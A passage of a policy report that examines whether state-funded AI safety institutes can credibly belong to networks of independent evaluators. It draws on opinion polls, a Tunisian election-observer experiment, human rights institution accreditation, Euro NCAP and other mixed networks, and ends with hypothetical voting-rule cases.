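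The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and it supports AISI's claim that public funding protects it from commercial pressure. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. The threat of a repeat measurement may have mattered just as much. The state also had little reason to protect Gujarat's factories, which were ordinary businesses, whereas a government may be counting on a particular AI company for investment.

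Tech Policy Press's proposal for an AI Assessment Fund copies only part of the Gujarat design. AI companies would pool the money, and their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start the fund. Pooling would stop one company from cancelling its evaluator's fee, but the companies together could still underfund it. They would have less power if contributions were compulsory and someone else chose the evaluators.

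The repeat measurements are the most useful part for a state institute to copy, because they work no matter who provides the funding. A network could pick some of the institute's reports at random and have a member that the institute doesn't fund repeat the tests. Evaluators can already do this with models that anyone can download. For closed models, the second evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, so developers would have to agree to the check before anyone knew the institute's result.

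## What surveys and experiments show about trust in state-funded bodies

More Americans want AI models tested by independent experts than by the government, and fewer still want developers to do the testing. In a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with American competitiveness in technology, 72% of adults thought independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% thought the government should, and 37% thought each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

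The figures add up to 157%, so many respondents chose more than one answer. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, and the real share is probably higher. Someone who chose both might welcome an institute and a non-profit working together, or might want two separate tests so that each can catch the other's mistakes. The percentages don't show how many respondents held each view.

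It is also unclear whom respondents meant by "independent experts". They could have counted AISI's staff if they were thinking of independence from companies, but would not have if they were thinking of university scientists. The 24-point gap between experts and government is therefore a poor estimate of how much trust AISI loses by being part of the state.

### Trust in government depends on the question

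The government does worse in polls about trust than in polls about who should do the testing. Fathom (2025), an AI governance organisation, interviewed 2,036 people across the United States in late August and early September 2025. More of them trusted technology companies than the federal government to govern AI. In a survey of 3,007 adults for Bentley University and Gallup's *Business in Society Report* (2025), respondents gave a similar ranking of who acts in society's best interest.

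| Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI systems before release? (Vigers and Lall) | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Whom do you trust to govern AI? (Fathom) | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| Whom do you trust to act in society's best interest? (Bentley University and Gallup) | not asked | 31% | 43% |

The government comes ahead of companies only on testing. One explanation is that a company testing its own model has a stake in the result. Another is that people can want the government to do a job without thinking highly of it, just as people who distrust the police can still want them to investigate burglaries. The surveys also worded their questions differently. Gallup asked about "each company", while Fathom asked about technology companies in general.

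People trust companies less on AI than in general. In the same survey of 3,007 adults, Gallup (2025) found that 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023, while 43% trusted them to act in society's interest. The question was about businesses that use AI, most of which don't build it, so the answers are only a rough guide to trust in a developer such as OpenAI.

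The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how the most advanced systems develop. Technology companies came fourth. The three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, independent scientific organisations and national regulators, so distrust of the federal government evidently doesn't stop people from wanting a regulator.

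Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. People were more suspicious of industry; 43% said that rules drafted by companies mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said that they mainly protect the public.

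I don't put much weight on the 89%. Respondents did not have to give anything up or choose between testers, and the same share supported making companies publish their safety tests, so many were probably endorsing safety in general. Verasight also ran the poll on 18 and 19 June 2026, before the July incident with AISI's agents, so it can't show whether the incident damaged trust in state testers.

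All these polls are American, and none of the questions above mentions AISI or CAISI. The questions measure reactions to the words "government" and "independent", which may be what people judge by when they first hear of an institute. They don't measure how people would respond after learning about its findings.

### An experiment with election observers

Election observers are a good comparison for AI safety institutes because they also inspect something most people can't inspect themselves, and because governments sponsor many of them. Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, tested how observers' identity affected Tunisians' trust in an election. They also measured perceptions of the observers' capability and bias separately.

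Observers can make an election more credible in two ways. A government that plans to cheat has reason not to invite them, so inviting them suggests that it plans not to cheat. If it cheats anyway, the observers may catch it. Neither works if the observers can't recognise fraud or don't want to report it, because a cheating government could then invite them without much risk of being exposed. A developer that volunteers its model for testing sends a similar signal, which is just as weak if the tester is incompetent or friendly to the developer.

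The experiment followed the presidential run-off of 21 December 2014, the first since Tunisia's revolution. Over the next two weeks, interviewers questioned 1,107 adults face to face in the local Arabic dialect and rolled dice to assign each person to one of six groups. Five groups each heard a short text about a different set of observers, from the Arab League, the European Union, the African Union, American organisations or Tunisian organisations, all of which had observed the election. According to the text, the Tunisian government had invited the observers, who had watched the voting and counting around the country and planned to report any fraud or intimidation. The sixth group heard nothing about observers.

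Everyone then answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people. Bush and Prather added the answers into a score from 0 to 2. People who had heard about observers also said how capable the observers were of detecting fraud, and whether the observers had preferred one party or supported the democratic process whatever the outcome.

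Hearing about observers did not change the election's credibility on average. Only hearing about Arab League observers raised it, even though most of the League's members are autocracies and specialists have a low opinion of its missions. The next table converts the regression results into odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Observers | Odds of a higher credibility score, against hearing nothing | Odds of seeming capable, against American observers | Odds of seeming biased, against American observers |
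|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 1.65 | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| European Union | 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Tunisian organisations | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| American organisations | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| African Union | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Tunisians saw the African Union's observers as the least biased but not as especially capable, and hearing about them did not make the election seem more credible. They saw the EU's observers as nearly as capable as the Arab League's but somewhat more partisan, and hearing about them didn't help either. These results are what one would expect if observers need to seem both capable and unbiased. In AI evaluation, this would mean that a network gains little from a member that is widely seen as neutral if its tests are not respected.

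The evidence for this is not strong. The Arab League's advantage over hearing nothing has a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the odds ratio of 1.65 is compatible with anything from no effect to almost a tripling of the odds. Its advantage over the African Union and the American organisations is clearer. With about 185 people in each group and three-quarters of the comparison group giving the election full marks, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a change of at least about 13 percentage points. The other four groups of observers may have had smaller effects that the experiment couldn't detect.

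The Arab League scored 0.12 points higher than the other observers on the two-point scale, and Bush and Prather estimate that about 0.05 of that came through its reputation for being capable and unbiased. They acknowledge that the 0.05 estimate is only a correlation, because they assigned the observers at random but could not assign people's opinions of them.

Another reason for caution is that the questions about the observers came after those about the election, so some people may have rated the observers to fit the answer they had just given. Supporters of the winner, Beji Caid Essebsi, had about 72% lower odds than other voters of calling the observers biased. The students at Yale also judged articles more favorably when they already agreed with them. An AI institute should expect people who like a finding to call the institute independent and people who dislike it to call the institute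 captured.

### Liking the sponsor was not enough

Bush and Prather found no sign that Tunisians believed whichever sponsor they liked best. In the first round of the survey, 80% felt favourably towards the EU and 72% towards Tunisian NGOs, compared with 63% towards Arab states. In a separate survey in 2013, only 19% of Tunisians had much confidence in the Arab League. Yet the League's observers did more for the election's credibility than observers from the more popular sponsors.

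People with little general trust in a state body may therefore still trust it on a particular question. The share of Americans who trust their federal government to act in society's interest, 31%, doesn't reliably predict how many would believe a CAISI report on a Chinese model, or on an American one. Similarly, the popularity of NGOs didn't make Tunisian observers persuasive. Tunisians saw these observer groups as among the more biased, perhaps because the observers had a stake in who governed the country and some belonged to political parties.

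The Arab League probably seemed neutral because its members wanted different things. Saudi Arabia backed secular parties in the region, Qatar backed Islamists, and Kuwait and Oman took no side, so an observer that answered to all of them had no obvious candidate to favour. This suggests that a joint AI evaluation could be more believable if it included states with opposing interests. Chinese readers may see the joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI as the work of two allies with the same reason to find fault. A joint report that included China's own researchers would be harder for them to dismiss.

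State sponsors can also affect what election observers report. Bush and Prather cite research by Judith Kelley, who found that observers were less likely to denounce elections in countries that received a lot of foreign aid, probably because of the interests of the governments that paid for the missions. Readers therefore have some reason to discount reports when the sponsor has a stake in the conclusions.

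An observer can also lose trust by withholding its findings. After Kenya's violent 2007 presidential election, critics accused the International Republican Institute, an American observer group, of bias because it withheld an exit poll that suggested the declared winner had lost. Whatever the reason for the delay, it left people to guess at the institute's motives. AISI takes a similar risk when it publishes "where possible" without giving a date.

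State sponsorship did not always lower trust in Tunisia. An association of governments did best, ahead of local NGOs. The American observers seem to have been trusted less because people believed their sponsor took sides in Tunisian politics. The American polls fit this reading, since the government is trusted more on testing, where the company has the obvious stake, than on governing AI in general. I still expect CAISI's state ties to hurt its credibility more when it tests DeepSeek than when it tests a model from OpenAI.

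### How far the Tunisian result travels

Bush and Prather told people what the observers did but left out their conclusions. All the observers had endorsed the election, with minor criticisms, so the experiment can't show how people react when a distrusted body delivers bad news. They suspect that an endorsement would be most persuasive from an observer that people thought capable and biased against giving one. Calvert's argument about biased advisers predicts the same, but Bush and Prather did not test it.

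The text also didn't mention money. Tunisians heard only the name of a country or organisation and inferred who was behind it, so the experiment tested perceived sponsorship. An AI institute's audience may not know who funds it either. A reader who sees "AI Security Institute" in a headline might take it for a government office, a charity or a company.

People who had not previously heard of any observers changed their minds the most. This suggests that first impressions of an AI institute will matter, because few people can have a settled opinion about one. Opinions about AI itself may be becoming more settled. Gallup (2026) found in June that 68% of American adults considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier.

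The audiences also differ. Every Tunisian voter had a personal stake in the election and could see observers at the polling station, whereas AISI writes mainly for officials, developers and other researchers. A result about the public may be a poor guide to how those readers would react.

### Experts and the public

Experts and the public can disagree sharply about the same body. Scholars have criticised the Arab League for sending small observer teams for only a few days and for lacking a standard method, and its mission to Tunisia had the same weaknesses. Tunisians nevertheless ranked its observers among the most trusted, perhaps because the observers shared their language and religion and came from an organisation with wealthy members.

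Polls of the general public can't show whether specialists trust AISI more or less than the public does. Specialists may trust it more than someone who notices only that it belongs to the government, because they can read its methods and compare its results with their own. They may also trust it less, because they know more about its unpublished tests and about staff who came from AI companies.

The Evals-Consensus project offers some evidence of whether specialists from different camps can agree. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes the project as a protocol registered in advance, with contributors from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

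The project published its first guidance by June, along with a statement signed by individuals and organisations from several sectors. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting the results. The practices that the experts judged appear to come from a systematic review published with *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Two reviewers worked on each step of that review, but it may favour highly cited work over newer or marginal views.

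This kind of agreement is far more relevant to whether an institute is capable than to whether it is biased, since an institute could follow every recommended method and still let a minister delay the report. A consensus also doesn't show whether state institutes sided with auditors or with developers, because a Delphi study is designed to bring people's answers closer together. Each group's first-round ratings would be more useful, particularly on publication and conflicts of interest, where an institute's duties to its government might lead it to disagree with auditors.

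### How to test the dual role itself

None of these polls or experiments tests the dual role. The Tunisian groups each heard about one kind of observer, and nobody heard that a government's observers and an NGO's belonged to the same association. A survey experiment could fill the gap by giving people a short, realistic report on an AI model and varying what they learn about its author:

- A non-profit wrote the report, and it belongs to a network of non-profits.
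- The same non-profit wrote it, but the network also includes a state institute.
- A state institute wrote it, and it belongs to no network.
- The same institute wrote it and belongs to a network of non-profits.

Comparing the first two versions would show how the institute's membership affects trust in the non-profit, and comparing the last two would show how it affects trust in the institute. Half the readers of each version should see a report that clears the model and half a report that finds a serious flaw, which makes eight groups.

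People would estimate the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, then read about a specific model and estimate the chance for that one. The change in their estimate measures credibility as this report defines it. A separate random sample should rate the author's competence and bias without first estimating the risk, to avoid the ordering problem in the Tunisian survey.

Comparing reactions to clean and adverse reports helps separate reasoned distrust from dislike of the label. If readers fear that a government suppresses bad news, the institute's membership should make them trust a clean report from the non-profit less but barely change their trust in an adverse one, as in the earlier worked example. If trust in both falls equally, people are probably reacting to the word "government". Either result would help a network decide whether to admit an institute.

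Such a study is feasible if the effect is fairly large. If the outcome is whether a reader accepts the report's conclusion, and about half do, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 390 people per group. That is roughly 3,100 across all the study's groups, about the size of Gallup's June 2026 survey. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 12,500 people. Testing whether the effect of membership differs by five points between clean and adverse reports would take twice as many.

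The researchers should run the study in both Britain and the United States, and ask participants beforehand how much they trust their government. They should also repeat it with officials, journalists and professional evaluators, who are the most likely to read a real report. There are too few professional evaluators to recruit thousands, but each could judge several reports with the author and network varied at random. A few hundred people could then provide enough comparisons to detect a moderate effect.

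## When mixed networks accept state-funded members

Someone who wants to keep state-funded institutes out of independent evaluator networks could argue as follows:

1. A network's label has value because the network's members are independent.
2. A state-funded institute is not independent of its government.
3. Audiences read the label without checking each member.
4. Admitting the institute therefore misleads audiences and lowers the label's value.

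A network's label can also stand for competence, and a skilled state institute would add to that. But this is a weaker reason to admit one if the network advertises itself as independent.

A state institute is not fully independent of its government, but independence from the party being judged matters most. Two companies in a contract dispute rarely object that the government pays the judge, but a company suing the government will care a great deal about whether a minister can dismiss the judge. Most AI evaluations resemble the contract dispute, since the party being judged is a developer such as OpenAI, which neither funds AISI nor appoints its director.

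This is the best objection to the argument, but it is weaker when ministers want something from the developer, such as a new data centre. A network would therefore have to reassess the institute's independence for each evaluation.

Audiences also vary in how much they check who belongs to a network. Officials and developers can read a member list, and labelling the state members would help everyone else. Journalists in a hurry may still misdescribe the network, as NPR arguably did when it called the AI Evaluator Forum an industry group.

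The conclusion combines two harms that may occur years apart. The label will deserve less trust once the institute joins, but if audiences never check, they will trust it as much as before until someone exposes the tie. A network shouldn't take an absence of complaints as proof that its members' government ties do no harm.

Excluding state institutes would not keep governments out of the field either. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed six third-party evaluators as of September 2023 but could name partners for only two, the Alignment Research Center and RAND. Both worked with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI that November. They proposed a consortium that would include AI developers as well as evaluators. Including developers would threaten the consortium's independence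 from the companies being judged far more than including a state institute would.

### Human rights commissions paid for by governments

A national human rights institution is a public body that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights. It is a harder case than an AI institute, because the party it judges is often the government that pays for it. Almost 120 countries have one, according to Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*

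These institutions largely wrote their own rules. United Nations (2005) traces them to a workshop in Paris in October 1991, and the UN General Assembly adopted them two years later as the Paris Principles. The text, in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Principles relating to the Status of National Institutions (Paris Principles)*, accepts state funding but tries to prevent state control:

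- The constitution or a law must set out the institution's mandate and composition.
- It must have enough money for its own staff and premises, free of financial control that might affect its independence.
- An official act must appoint its members for a specific period.
- It must be free to take up any question within its remit without asking a higher authority.
- It must be able to address the public directly.

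The Principles also call for a membership that represents NGOs, trade unions, universities and other parts of society. Government departments may take part, but only as advisers. A state institute that joined an evaluator network as a non-voting observer would be in much the same position.

AISI would fail several of these tests. No law sets out its mandate, Peter Kyle instructed it on what to test, and it promises to publish only "where possible". The Principles therefore show how a state-funded body could become more independent of its government, but they don't support the claim that AISI has done so.

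#### A grade and a separate seat

Every five years, a committee of representatives from other national institutions reviews whether each member of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) complies with the Principles. According to The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls*, an A means full compliance and a B means partial. Kenya's commission kept its A at the November 2026 review session, so it retains the right to take part independently in the UN Human Rights Council.

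At the Council, a national institution with A status speaks separately from both its government's delegation and NGOs. ISHR (2021) argues that this position between the state and civil society can give the institution's recommendations particular weight, because the government established it but doesn't run it. Diplomats can tell what kind of body is speaking without looking it up. The Chinese groups that ICIJ investigated, by contrast, spoke from seats meant for NGOs.

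Audiences may not check an institution's independence themselves, but the grade and the separate seat show them the result of GANHRI's check. They then depend on how well GANHRI checks.

#### Which safeguards matter

Linos and Pegram found that formal safeguards contributed greatly to the effectiveness of national human rights institutions, even under authoritarian governments and in countries changing regime. Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator's actual independence. Both findings can be right, because a safeguard can help on average even if some bodies do well without it and others fail despite having it. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since an institution can be independent without being effective.

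A mandate to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. An AI institute could copy this by letting researchers and the public report flaws in models, then publishing what it did about each report. People whose complaints it had handled well would have a reason to defend it against a hostile minister.

The wording of safeguards also matters. Linos and Pegram (2016) compared 22 safeguards in 107 countries with the wording of the Paris Principles. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, although the Principles are not binding. Where the Principles described a task flexibly, authoritarian states ignored it or reduced their efforts. Linos and Pegram conclude that flexible wording may be no better than leaving the task out.

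"Where possible" is flexible wording, unlike a fixed publication date. Britain is a democracy, so we can't infer from the finding about authoritarian states that its government will exploit the vagueness. But an international network has to write rules for every government that might join, including future ones.

A research review by the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2018) also highlights complaint handling and formal safeguards, along with public legitimacy and national inquiries. The institute is itself a national human rights institution, so it isn't a neutral judge of what such bodies achieve. Its list is still useful because it includes public support as well as legal protection.

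#### Fourteen years of warnings to India

India's National Human Rights Commission shows how slowly peer review can work. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) says the accreditation committee formally raised concerns in 2011 and repeated them in five later years. The committee deferred its decision in 2016, granted A status in 2017, and deferred again in 2023 and 2024. It recommended B status in March 2025.

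According to the Indian news site The Wire, the committee's reasons were that police officers took part in the commission's investigations, which might affect its impartiality, and that the government could appoint a senior civil servant as the commission's secretary general. The committee also wanted a more transparent process for choosing the commission's members. These concerns are all about who works for the commission and who selects them, the same factors that were the best guide to Chinese GONGOs.

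The Wire reports in another article that the commission called the grounds for the decision "wholly unjustifiable, unreasonable, unsustainable and arbitrary". Because the commission challenged the decision, the downgrade could not take effect for a year. Human Rights Watch (2025) published a statement by human rights groups noting that the national institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe had supported the challenge. These institutions may have sincerely thought the decision unfair, but an institution that will face its own review has some reason to prefer lenient reviewers.

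GANHRI rejected the challenge in December 2025, about 14 years after the committee's first warning. It then moved the next review from March to November 2026. In early December, *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) still described the downgrade as a recommendation.

Peer review sometimes leads to a lower grade. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* lists downgrades in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela between 2007 and 2015. It also cites a complaint by the human rights group Alkarama that Qatar's committee kept its A in 2016 despite a lack of independence from the executive. In October 2025 the accreditation committee held a special review of Iraq's commission and recommended a B, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025).

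A regional network went further in October 2026. Malay Mail's *Myanmar rights commission disqualified from South-east Asian rights forum, loses 2027 chairmanship* (2026) reports that the forum of South-East Asian institutions disqualified Myanmar's commission, which had been in line to lead it. The commission was able to remain in the forum for more than five years after the army seized power in February 2021.

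### Separate votes for states and NGOs

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has had governments and NGOs as members since 1948. At its congress, a motion normally needs one majority among states and government agencies and another among NGOs and indigenous peoples' organisations, so governments can't outvote the NGOs and publish the result in everyone's name. A network with this rule can admit states without misleading audiences, because its resolutions show that both groups agreed.

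IUCN's requirement that motions win separate majorities among governments and NGOs also lets governments block motions that NGOs support. In 2012 IUCN met on the South Korean island of Jeju, where residents were protesting against the construction of a naval base. A motion critical of the project won a majority of the NGO votes cast but failed among the governments, so IUCN did not adopt it. The separate counts at least showed that governments had blocked it.

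A similar rule would be dangerous for AI evaluators, because state institutes with their own chamber could veto a warning about a model. A conservation policy may need government support to have any effect, but a safeguard's failure is a fact whether or not a government agrees. A network that wanted joint statements would need to let its non-state members publish without the state members' consent.

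### Declared money at the United Nations

The UN lets NGOs with consultative status accept government support if they disclose it. Resolution 1996/31 of its Economic and Social Council requires them to openly declare any financial or other support from a government, direct or indirect. They may also have members chosen by governments, as long as those members don't interfere with the free expression of the NGO's views. A body founded by a government does not count as an NGO under the resolution.

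These rules address undeclared state membership and are strict as written. But they did not keep out the Chinese GONGOs described earlier, which more often had officials in senior posts than received most of their funding from the state.

The declarations also go to a committee of 19 governments, some of which have their own GONGOs to protect. A delegate listening to a speech in Geneva doesn't see the declarations. An evaluator network could do better by also asking about appointments and including the answers in every report.

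### Testers of cars and household goods

Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI evaluation. Its members have included the British, Dutch, German and Swedish governments, motoring clubs such as Germany's ADAC, and a consortium of consumer groups. Buyers see a star rating and seldom ask who belongs to the association. They don't need to, because it publishes its test procedures and rival carmakers can check whether a car deserved its rating.

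Euro NCAP gained credibility early through a dispute with carmakers, who complained in 1997 that its standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four stars within months.

Some governments have a financial interest in carmakers. The French government, which has been a member of Euro NCAP, owns about 15% of Renault. Renault's Laguna became the first car to receive five stars in 2001, which might lead some readers to suspect favoritism. But in 2021 Euro NCAP gave Renault's Zoe no stars. One harsh result doesn't prove that governments never influence a rating, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting Renault.

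Euro NCAP's most embarrassing member was a private motoring club, ADAC, which admitted in 2014 that it had greatly inflated the number of votes in its own award for Germany's favourite car. The scandal did not involve Euro NCAP's crash tests. It shows that a network can't protect its label just by excluding governments, since a club that didn't answer to a government had still invented figures.

Consumer groups define independence mainly as freedom from business and party politics. Consumers International reserves full membership for organisations that meet this kind of test and has offered government bodies a separate class of membership. International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), the consortium that belongs to Euro NCAP, requires its members to refuse advertising and be independent of industry, commerce and political parties. Its members include Stiftung Warentest, even though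 the German government founded that organisation and gives it a grant.

These rules support the view that independence from whoever is being judged matters most. Governments rarely have a stake in the results of consumer product tests, such as which toaster is rated best. If a government did have a stake, ICRT's conditions would offer little protection, because it could influence a test without buying an advertisement or joining a political party.

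The rules don't ensure competence either. In January 2007 *Consumer Reports*, whose publisher had helped found Consumers International, reported that most of the infant car seats it tested had failed. It withdrew the report within two weeks, after the American road-safety agency found that the side-impact tests had simulated a crash at more than 70 miles an hour instead of the intended 38. State bodies can catch independent testers' mistakes, which is a good reason to keep the two in contact.

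### Public funding as an entry condition

The International Network of Agencies for Health Technology Assessment (INAHTA), founded in 1993, requires its members to have the kind of state funding that usually raises suspicion. Its members assess whether drugs, devices and other treatments work and are worth their cost. To join, an agency must be non-profit, be linked to a national or regional government, and get at least half its funding from public sources.

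This makes sense because the companies that make the treatments are the ones being judged. A state institute that tests AI models can make the same argument, and an evaluator funded mainly by developers' fees would fail INAHTA's test. But a government that buys medicines also has an interest in the verdict, because it saves money when an agency judges an expensive drug to be poor value. That gives readers reason to be somewhat more suspicious of a harsh verdict on a costly treatment than of a favourable one.

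Public funding also leaves an agency exposed to political pressure. In 1994 the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research issued guidance on acute back pain that gave surgery only a small role. Back surgeons lobbied against the agency, and Congress came close to abolishing it before settling for a large budget cut. The agency did not need the surgeons' money, but they could still put pressure on it through Congress, which controlled its budget. An AI developer with friends in government could do the same to a state institute.

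### State experts and their critics share a dataset

In 1997 a French study suggested a link between childhood leukaemia and radioactive discharges from the nuclear reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy. Ministers appointed the Nord-Cotentin radioecology group to investigate. Its members included experts from the state's nuclear safety institute and from nuclear site operators. It also included representatives of NGOs that had been measuring radiation themselves because they distrusted the institute and the operators.

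The group collected about 500,000 measurements from all sides and used them to estimate the doses local children had received. In 1999 it concluded that the discharges would have caused far less than one case of leukaemia in the area over almost two decades. Few of the group's members could have been considered neutral, but each side could check the other's figures and assumptions. This seriously challenges the idea that a network's value comes only from its members' independence.

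Not all the NGOs accepted the conclusion. ACRO, a local association with its own laboratory, recorded reservations, including one about the uncertainty of the estimates. The group dealt with that question in a later phase of its work. Publishing the disagreement made the result look weaker in 1999, but it showed readers where the estimate was most open to doubt and gave the group a reason to improve it.

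Sharing data doesn't fill the gaps where nobody took measurements. Most of the figures came from the operators, who had far more equipment than the NGOs and had monitored the sites for longer. An AI network that pooled results would have a similar weakness if a state institute ran most of the tests, particularly if only the institute had access to the models.

### Conditions that recur

Five conditions recur across these networks, although no network meets all of them:

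- Readers can see a member's status, as they can when a national human rights institution speaks from its own seat. A declaration in a committee's files is not enough.
- A state member has no vote on findings, or one that can't block them.
- A member withdraws when it has a stake in the result. Medical guideline panels do this more strictly than most of the networks described here.
- Members can publish their disagreements, as ACRO did.
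- The network can demote or remove a member for cause, within months and after hearing evidence from outsiders.

These conditions come from networks that survived. Networks that collapsed under similar rules would be harder to find, so the conditions are weaker evidence than they may seem. The cases of Euro NCAP and the Nord-Cotentin group also suggest that open methods and data can sometimes make up for members who aren't independent.

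Limited voting rights are already familiar in AI policy. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three classes of member for that network of governments. Core members would vote, associate members would join working groups without voting, and observers would contribute expertise without a formal role in decisions. The paper suggested that AI companies might be limited to observer status because full membership could cause real or perceived industry capture. An NGO network could apply the same reasoning to governments.

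Observer status may also suit the institute. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if they know an institute will share the results widely. A full member might have to share test results with the rest of the network, while an observer could more easily keep its agreements with developers separate.

### Two imaginary institutes

Alder and Birch are imaginary state institutes with the same staff, budget and tests, and similar ministers. Each joins a network of nine skilled, honest non-profits. Alder is a non-voting observer, and its network says so in every report. Birch is a full member of a network that describes all its members as independent civil-society evaluators.

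Suppose both networks issue a joint warning about a model only if every voting member agrees, and otherwise report "no agreed concern". As in the earlier worked example, assume that 20% of models have a serious flaw and that a clean report from a skilled and honest evaluator lowers the chance of a flaw to 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that the nine non-profits pool their work and together perform like that one evaluator.

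Birch's minister dislikes bad news, so Birch uses its vote to block half of the warnings that the others support. Alder's minister would like to do the same, but Alder has no vote. The table shows the effect of the vote separately from the effect of the declaration.

| Institute's status | Chance of a flaw after "no agreed concern" | What readers believe |
|---|---|---|
| Declared observer (Alder) | 5% | 5% |
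| Undeclared observer | 5% | 5%, at least until they discover the tie |
| Declared full member | 13% | 13%, if they know how often it blocks warnings |
| Undeclared full member (Birch) | 13% | 5% |

Taking away the institute's vote makes the network's reports more reliable. Declaring the institute's status lets readers judge the reports correctly, though it doesn't change them. Alder's network does both, so the argument against the dual role fails there, but it succeeds for Birch's network, which does neither.

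The voting rule matters as much as the class of membership. If a simple majority could issue a warning, Birch's vote would change nothing when the other nine members agreed, and its network's reports would be as reliable as Alder's. The network would still mislead readers about who its members were. When somebody found out, the non-profits could lose credibility over reports that Birch had not affected.

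Alder could also gain influence without a vote. Suppose it funds three of the nine non-profits. Under the unanimity rule, a single grantee afraid of losing its money could block a warning that Alder's minister disliked. The network would need to disclose the grants and make the grantees withdraw from decisions in which Alder had a stake. Dropping the unanimity rule would be simpler.

Some readers will distrust Alder's network whatever its rules are, because they dislike any connection with a government. The network could reasonably decide that keeping those readers matters more than having Alder's expertise. That would be a judgment about its audience and wouldn't mean that its reports had become less accurate.

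### When the government is building the model

A third imaginary institute, Cedar, is a declared observer without a vote, like Alder. But Cedar's government is training its own language model and has asked the network to test it. The government is now being judged, so Cedar can no longer answer its critics by pointing to its independence from AI companies. Cedar also fails the AI Evaluator Forum's test for control by the system provider.

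Observer status isn't enough here, because if Cedar attends the network's meetings, it may learn the test questions in advance and could pass them to the team building the model. It may also see a draft report before the network has settled on its conclusions. The government would then know more about the test than a private developer would.

Cedar should therefore leave the evaluation entirely, and so should any member that depends on its grants. The government can still give the network access to the model, answer questions and point out factual errors before publication, on the same terms as any other developer. The published report should say that Cedar withdrew and why.

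Cedar could still test the model and publish its own results, labelled as the developer's tests. As with the reluctant institute described earlier, its warnings would deserve more weight than its reports of finding no problems.

The case is less clear when a government only owns shares in the developer, pays for its computers or plans to buy its products. Renault's zero-star rating suggests that a minority stake need not corrupt a test with a published procedure. A network could let the institute stay as an observer if the tests were public and other members could repeat them. If the government could delay the model's release or decide what went into the model, the network should treat the government as the developer.

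Cedar's government might reply that national human rights institutions judge the states that fund them, so Cedar should be allowed to take part. The argument would be stronger if Cedar had a mandate in law, a director with a fixed term and a firm right to publish. Even then, the network would need a quick way to deal with interference, because an AI model may be obsolete within a year. GANHRI took about 14 years to go from first raising formal concerns about India's human rights commission to rejecting the challenge to the commission's downgrade.
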